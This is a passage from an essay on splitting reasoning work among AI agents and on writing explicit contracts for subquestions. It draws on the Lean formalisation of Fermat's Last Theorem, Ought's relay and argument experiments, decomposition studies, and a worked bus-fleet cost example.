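Definitions are different, because other people's proofs can depend on their exact form. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, defines a number as even if it equals *r* + *r* for some *r*. A proof that uses this form directly may stop working if somebody changes the definition to "leaves no remainder when divided by 2", even though the meaning stays the same. Shared definitions are therefore like the shared tables in Parnas's step-based index program, and workers need to agree on them early.

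Ordinary code can have proofs too, but it often lacks ready-made contracts. *VERDICT* (2026) describes agents that prove properties of different functions in parallel. If a function calls another whose contract isn't available yet, the agent reads the called function's code and writes a provisional contract for it. The agent doesn't have to wait, but it does have to read the implementation details that Parnas wanted to hide. The provisional contract describes what the code does now, which may be more than its developer would promise.

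### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked version, in Lean. Anthropic reports that the work took 11 days and that the proof runs to 13 million lines, with about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

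The first attempts also produced Lean code, but they failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group that built the platform used in the successful attempt, adds that the agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work. Exact statements were evidently not enough without a shared record of which statements the project needed and who could work on them.

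Prove2Me keeps that record as a graph in which each point is a theorem statement and each link shows that one theorem relies on another. The links can't form a circle, which prevents two theorems from being each other's only support, as the false router interfaces were. Agents use the graph to decide what to prove next. The platform stores statements and proofs in separate files, which also saves computing time. It gives each statement a plain English description so that agents can find and reuse it.

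The agents wrote most of the statements. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the final theorem, though they sometimes commented on priorities. Before an agent started on a proof, other agents usually checked whether the statement was true, and they caught several false ones. If Lean works as intended, it will never accept a proof of a false statement, but it can't detect that an attempt is hopeless, so without the check an agent could have spent days trying to prove a false statement.

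A theorem's statement also doesn't show how much work the proof will take. On the fourth day, one agent was reviewing another's estimate that a lemma would take a few days. By thinking through the suggested proof, it found that the proof relied on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, a major result that the project expected to take months. This was a hidden dependency in the schedule. The lemma's statement didn't mention Ribet's theorem and had no need to.

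### The wrong statement, correctly proved

The checker itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one in Lean with a tiny, invalid proof of the theorem that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Using a separately written checker as well is a sensible precaution against such bugs, and Anthropic also ran the agents' proof through one.

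A mistaken statement or definition is harder to guard against. Suppose somebody defines an even number as one that equals 4 × *r* for some *r*. Both theorems in the example would still be true, since the sum of two multiples of four is a multiple of four, and Lean would accept their proofs. But the theorems would no longer be about even numbers, and anyone who relied on their names would be misled. A theorem can also have conditions that nothing can meet, which makes it true and often easy to prove, but useless.

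For Fermat's Last Theorem, this danger was small for the final statement, which uses only elementary terms. A program also confirmed that the statement matches the version already in Mathlib. If the checker is sound, a badly chosen definition among the 29,500 intermediate theorems could waste the agents' time but could not make the final theorem false. Readers can therefore know that the final theorem holds without reading the intermediate ones, but a mathematician who wants to use one of those for something else has to check what its terms mean.

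Other projects don't have a single top-level statement. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, used thousands of agents to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Readers of such a library want its definitions as well as its theorems. Lean can check that a theorem follows from the definitions, but someone who knows the subject still has to compare the definitions with the book.

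## Writing contracts for subquestions

Few of the questions people want to divide can be written as theorems in Lean, so the decomposer usually has to use plain English, which workers may interpret differently. Researchers have tried dividing reasoning among people and language models. Most didn't set out to test contracts, but their results show what subquestions tend to leave out.

### Ten minutes each

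*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a relay with 103 volunteer programmers in late 2018, which Ought lists among its experiments on factored cognition. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen any of it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Together, the relay players spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

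This is weak evidence against dividing the work, because the players were new to the format and only 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people. How they got stuck is more informative. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read them. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which didn't require understanding the puzzle.

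The longest chain had 41 players, and a one-line bug was still there at the end. The line set a number's first digit to "False" in a record the program kept. A player had to understand both the puzzle and the code to see that this was wrong, and ten minutes wasn't enough for that.

### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) divided the work more strictly. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. An argument passed only if all its steps did.

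Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. With the settings that worked best in hindsight, the step-by-step method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But with other plausible settings, only 60 percent of the claims it accepted were true.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Anyone who reads the whole review can tell that they are immature adults, since one has finished college, but this was hard to show in a short quotation. Ought describes the pattern like this:

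P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

Here *S* is the claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text. The claim looks probable to a judge who has only the quotation and very improbable to one who has read the full text. The quotation's meaning depends on the rest of the review, but the judge's step doesn't show that dependency.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the excitement was about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and no quotation from the review could state that the argument had a gap. The energy worker who notices that 200 buses are too few has a similar problem if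 they can report only litres and kilowatt-hours. Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations as well.

### What separate contexts gain and cost

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compared three ways for a 2023 model to reason about 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model either wrote out its reasoning freely, wrote and answered subquestions in one context, or answered each subquestion in a separate context.

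| | Free reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after researchers put a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. When a mistake in the written reasoning makes no difference to the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Separate contexts did best by this measure. They also used information hiding to give some protection from the user's wrong suggestion, because a worker who sees only a subquestion doesn't see the suggestion.

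Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points. Writing them in a single context lowered it by only 0.4 points, so most of the loss seems to come from separating the contexts. When a subquestion made no sense by itself, the model sometimes repeated it unchanged instead of rewriting it. Today's models may write better subquestions, so the size of the loss is mainly of historical interest.

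*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) lets the decomposer declare which subproblems depend on the answers to others. In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. The decomposer can label the first part P-1 and write the second as "Reverse the following list: {P-1}". The software replaces {P-1} with the first part's answer before it passes the second part to a worker, and each worker sees only its own subproblem.

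Dividing this task helped only on longer lists, because on short ones splitting and merging added more errors than they removed. Llama 3 70B did better without division on lists of five words, but better with it on lists of seven. For a simpler task, joining one letter from each word, division began to help somewhere between 10 and 20 words.

Mistakes in a subproblem often carried over into the merged answer, so the merging model was allowed to correct them. Some mistakes are easy to spot. If the decomposer mistypes a label, a worker may receive "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The merging model can detect the omission because it has the parent problem and all the subproblems. A savings figure in the wrong prices is harder to detect because nothing is missing.

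### A million steps with nothing left out

Separate contexts work well when the interface is complete. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used separate runs of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each run received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other, and it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

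Suppose a worker is right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case). Then an answer that wins by *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong and the winner needs a lead of three votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion. The chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right is then about 99.9 percent. Without voting, the system would make about a thousand mistakes on average.

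In this puzzle, a worker needs to know only the strategy, the position and the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, and they leave open how a system might find a good division by itself. The transport agency, by contrast, has to decide where to split its question, and nobody can list everything about its buses that might matter.

### Sub-agents with and without contracts

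*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing contracts for delegated subtasks. It uses skill packages, which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of work. A main agent can load the instructions into its own context and follow them, or it can give the subtask to a sub-agent, which follows them in a fresh context and returns only the result.

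One study used 64 long tasks to compare main agents that followed a package's instructions themselves with main agents that delegated the work to sub-agents. With packages written by people, which rarely specified inputs and outputs, every model tested did as well or better when the main agent followed the instructions itself. With new packages that specified what the sub-agent needs and what it returns, delegating worked better, though it used many more tokens.

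The result fits the idea that separate contexts need explicit interfaces. But the new packages also contained step-by-step procedures drawn from successful attempts at the same tasks. Sub-agents may have benefited from the procedures as much as from the contracts, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### A contract for Branch B

These experiments suggest what a subquestion needs besides the question itself. It should define its terms and units, list the assumptions the worker may make, and fix the form of the answer. It should also explain what the decomposer will do with the answer, and give the worker a way to report that the contract doesn't fit. Here is such a contract for Branch B of the bus question, about fuel savings:

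```
SUBQUESTION
  How much would the agency save on fuel over 12 years by
  running 200 electric buses instead of 200 diesel ones?
DEFINITIONS AND UNITS
  Saving = cost of diesel minus cost of electricity.
  US dollars, in today's prices.
YOU MAY ASSUME
  Both fleets cover the same total distance each year.
  Fuel prices stay at today's level. No discounting.
ANSWER
  One figure for each year, and the total for the fleet.
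HOW WE WILL USE IT
  We will subtract the extra cost of buying 200 electric
  buses, also in today's prices.
IF THIS DOESN'T FIT
  Name the line that is wrong, explain what you found,
  and give any partial answer you have.
```

The worker learns from the line about use that Branch A exists and which prices it uses. Agents in ParallACT's contradictory tasks gained a lot from seeing each other's requests, and this line gives the relevant part of the other request in one sentence.

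The last line resembles a feature of some software for delegating tasks. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) describes contracts with success criteria and a budget, for example a summary of at most 300 words that uses no more than 6,000 tokens. If the worker exceeds the budget, the software can return the output with an error that identifies the violation. The person or agent that delegated the task can then accept the output anyway or try another worker. Besides this mechanism for workers who break the contract, a subquestion needs one for workers who find that the contract itself is wrong.

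A decomposer can also add warnings to a contract. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a main agent assigns Lean proofs to sub-agents that can't see its conversation. It can give them a list of statements already known to be false, with counterexamples. A contract for the bus question could similarly warn against assuming that every electric bus can run all day on one charge, but only if the decomposer already knows that some can't.

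### When 200 buses become 220

With this contract, the worker on Branch B has no reason to add inflation, and the two answers combine into the correct loss of $2 million.

Now suppose the worker studies the bus routes to estimate electricity use, and finds that some electric buses can't finish the day on one charge. The agency would need 220 of them to replace 200 diesel buses. They would cost $165 million instead of $150 million, which raises the extra purchase cost from $50 million to $65 million. If the worker answers only the question as written, the decomposer still gets $48 million from Branch B and $50 million from Branch A, and understates the loss by $15 million even though both workers have kept their contracts.

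If the worker uses the last line to report the problem, the decomposer can send Branch A the new number. But suppose Branch B's contract had asked for the saving per bus, which is $240,000 over 12 years. The decomposer might then multiply by 220 buses and get $52.8 million. The total saving is still about $48 million, because the larger fleet covers the same total distance and each bus replaces less diesel.

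| | Savings | Extra purchase cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 buses, as planned | $48.0 million | $50 million | −$2.0 million |
| 220 buses, saving per bus multiplied by 220 | $52.8 million | $65 million | −$12.2 million |
| 220 buses, same total distance | $48.0 million | $65 million | −$17.0 million |

The agency would reject the electric buses in all three cases. But with a $15 million grant for them, the middle row would show a gain of $2.8 million and the bottom row a loss of $2 million.

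The choice of prices is a foreseeable dependency. A careful decomposer can find it before anyone starts work, because both branches involve money over time and economists already have a rule about it. The number of buses is a discovered dependency, which somebody finds only by doing part of the work. The distinction depends on who writes the contract, since a decomposer who had run electric buses before would probably have asked about range at the start.

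### The argument for writing interfaces first

The case for writing such contracts in advance rests on three premises:

1. When separate answers combine into a wrong one, the cause is an assumption that the workers didn't share.
2. Writing the interfaces forces the decomposer to name these assumptions.
3. Once an assumption has a name, a supervisor can check it by looking at one answer at a time.

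If all three are true, a supervisor can expose hidden dependencies without judging the whole argument at once. All three hold for the price basis, but none of them holds in general.

### Errors that everybody shares

Even when no assumptions clash, a combined answer can be wrong because the question was divided badly. In Ought's example of the film banned in China, all the subclaims could be true and the main claim still false, because the argument skipped a step.

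Workers can also all make the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) applied the one-move-per-worker method to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Each worker again received the strategy and the current position. Mistakes had been rare at every step in Towers of Hanoi. In Checkers Jumping most steps were easy, but once *n* reached 12, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, so more votes only confirmed the wrong move. With 13 pieces on each side, workers who voted on single moves never solved the puzzle. A fuller description of the position wouldn't have helped, because the workers already had all of it.

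*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which breaks a scientific claim into conditions and checks each one, explicitly treats the results of the checks as conditionally independent. A contract can undermine this independence. If Branch B's contract contains the false assumption that fuel prices will stay the same, every worker who follows it will make the same error.

One response is to let workers look further ahead. In Pushkin and Abbé's system, if the first votes on a move disagree, workers predict the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The system then votes again using those predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 pieces from 0 to 76 percent. Different models also struggled with largely different moves. Mixing models might therefore help, but Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

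For ordinary questions, the closest equivalent is a trial answer. The decomposer collects rough answers to all the subquestions, combines them, and checks whether the result makes sense before the careful work begins. This may reveal a missing step in the division. It is less likely to reveal a mistake that every worker makes confidently. Pushkin and Abbé's system has the same weakness, since it looks ahead only when the first votes disagree.

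### Writing down what nobody knows yet

The second premise is the weakest, because a decomposer can name only what it foresees. A complete contract for Branch A would have to specify 220 buses. Whoever writes it must first compare the routes with the batteries, which is a large part of answering the question. Specifying the subquestions fully may therefore amount to solving the problem.

*Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) has a rule that marks this limit. It rewrites problems to make the order of the subgoals and the dependencies between them explicit, but a rewrite may not add any fact that the original doesn't imply. Under this rule, a rewrite of the bus question could state that the two branches must use the same prices, but it couldn't mention 220 buses, because the question doesn't imply that number.

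The best reply is to allow contracts to change. *D²F-ReAG* (2026) answers subquestions in order and rewrites the related subquestions that remain whenever it rates an answer as reliable. If the fuel branch went first, the purchase branch would receive a question about 220 buses. *ConRAG* (2026) searches for evidence before it splits the question, so the decomposer has more information when it writes the plan. Each later subquestion has marked slots for the answers it depends on. Both methods make some workers wait, and *ConRAG*'s slots hold short answers. A slot for the annual saving would hold "$4.0 million" but not a warning about range, unless somebody had added a slot for warnings.

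Workers who can't wait need to hear about changes while they work. Xue and colleagues say that Contract-Coding, by Lin and colleagues, merges revisions only after all the agents in a stage have finished, when those that relied on the old version have already completed their modules. AECP requires workers to read a relevant revision before finishing. The same rule could apply to subquestions, so that the worker on branch A could not finish before reading that the fleet had grown.

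Trial answers also help here. Suppose the decomposer gives a bare version of Branch B to three workers, and two answer $48 million while the third answers $58.5 million. The decomposer learns that the subquestion has two readings, even if it hadn't considered inflation. But if all three workers assume that a bus can run all day on one charge, their answers will agree and the decomposer will learn nothing about range.

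### Sentences that no compiler checks

The third premise depends on somebody being able to tell whether an answer meets its contract, but a contract in plain English isn't checked automatically. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) sorts the constraints that a program places on a language model by how firmly the program enforces them. The table applies this scale to the bus question.

| Level | What enforces the constraint | Example |
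|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | Nothing, since the program states it and never verifies it | "Use today's prices" |
| Code-checked | A program tests the answer and rejects or repairs a bad one | The 12 yearly figures must add up to the total |
| Capability-bound | The worker has no means of breaking it | A worker who reports only litres and kilowatt-hours can't add inflation |

Most of the contract for Branch B is prompt-only, but a decomposer can move some lines to a higher level, for example by requesting yearly figures. If fuel use and prices stay the same, every year should show a saving of $4.0 million. A worker who adds inflation will report about $4.12 million for the first year and $4.24 million for the second, and a simple program can flag the rise.

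Another reply is to compare the branches' assumptions. Each answer can include the year of its prices and the number of buses it assumes, and a program can check that these entries match even if nobody has time to read the reasoning. This would catch a purchase cost for 220 buses next to savings calculated for 200, and somebody would then have to decide whether the savings needed to change. But an entry records only what the worker believes, and a worker can write "today's prices" above a total that includes inflation. The decomposer also still has to foresee which entries will need comparing.

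### A test on question trees

A version of STALE for questions could measure how much contracts help. Xia and colleagues could test each patch alone because they had a working program to add it to. For a question, a researcher could instead test each worker's answer by substituting it for the matching part of a complete reference solution.

Suppose the question is whether the electric buses pay for themselves, and prices rose by 25 percent between 2020 and 2026. Then there are two good reference solutions, one in 2020 prices and one in 2026 prices.

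| Extra purchase cost | Savings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million (2026 prices) | $48 million (2026 prices) | Loses $2 million |
| $40 million (2020 prices) | $38.4 million (2020 prices) | Loses $1.6 million |
| $40 million (2020 prices) | $48 million (2026 prices) | Appears to gain $8 million |

In the bottom row, the cost is correct when paired with the savings from the 2020 solution, and the savings are correct when paired with the cost from the 2026 solution. They fail only together. The test would go like this:

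1. Build many questions with known answers, each split into two branches that share a dependency. In half of them the dependency is foreseeable from the question. In the other half it appears only in a document that one worker reads, such as a report on the range of the buses.
2. Have separate workers answer the branches, and keep the questions where each answer gives the right result with at least one reference solution.
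3. Combine the workers' own answers by a fixed rule, and count how many of these questions now come out wrong.

If both answers pass separately on 80 questions and the combined answer fails on 20 of those, the interference rate is 25 percent. The researcher would repeat this with bare subquestions, with full contracts, and with contracts that lack the line for reporting a misfit. As in STALE, other workers would receive an accurate message about the other branch or see its finished answer. A single worker should also answer the whole question with the text of the contracts, because Chacón Sartori's single agent gained about as much from extra detail as the pair did.

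If the argument for contracts is right about foreseeable dependencies, full contracts should prevent most of the failures those dependencies cause. They should do little about dependencies discovered during the work unless workers can report what they find and somebody acts on it. The test should also check whether workers use the reporting line properly. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes TreeCut, a benchmark that generates arithmetic problems from a known tree of variables. Removing one link on the path to the answer makes the problem unsolvable. A researcher could remove such a link from a subquestion and count how many workers report the gap instead of guessing.

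Planted dependencies would show whether contracts work, but not how often real questions need them.

Nobody seems to have published such a test by early December 2026, and the closest studies each lack part of it. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has a model answer one subquestion with the answers to earlier ones taken as given, much like using reference answers. But its prompts also include the main question, so the workers aren't isolated. *Same Task, Different Statement* makes dependencies explicit but puts all the subgoals in one prompt. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used separate contexts and contracts, but they scored whole tasks, so their scores can't distinguish one sub-agent's mistake from a mismatch between two correct pieces of work.
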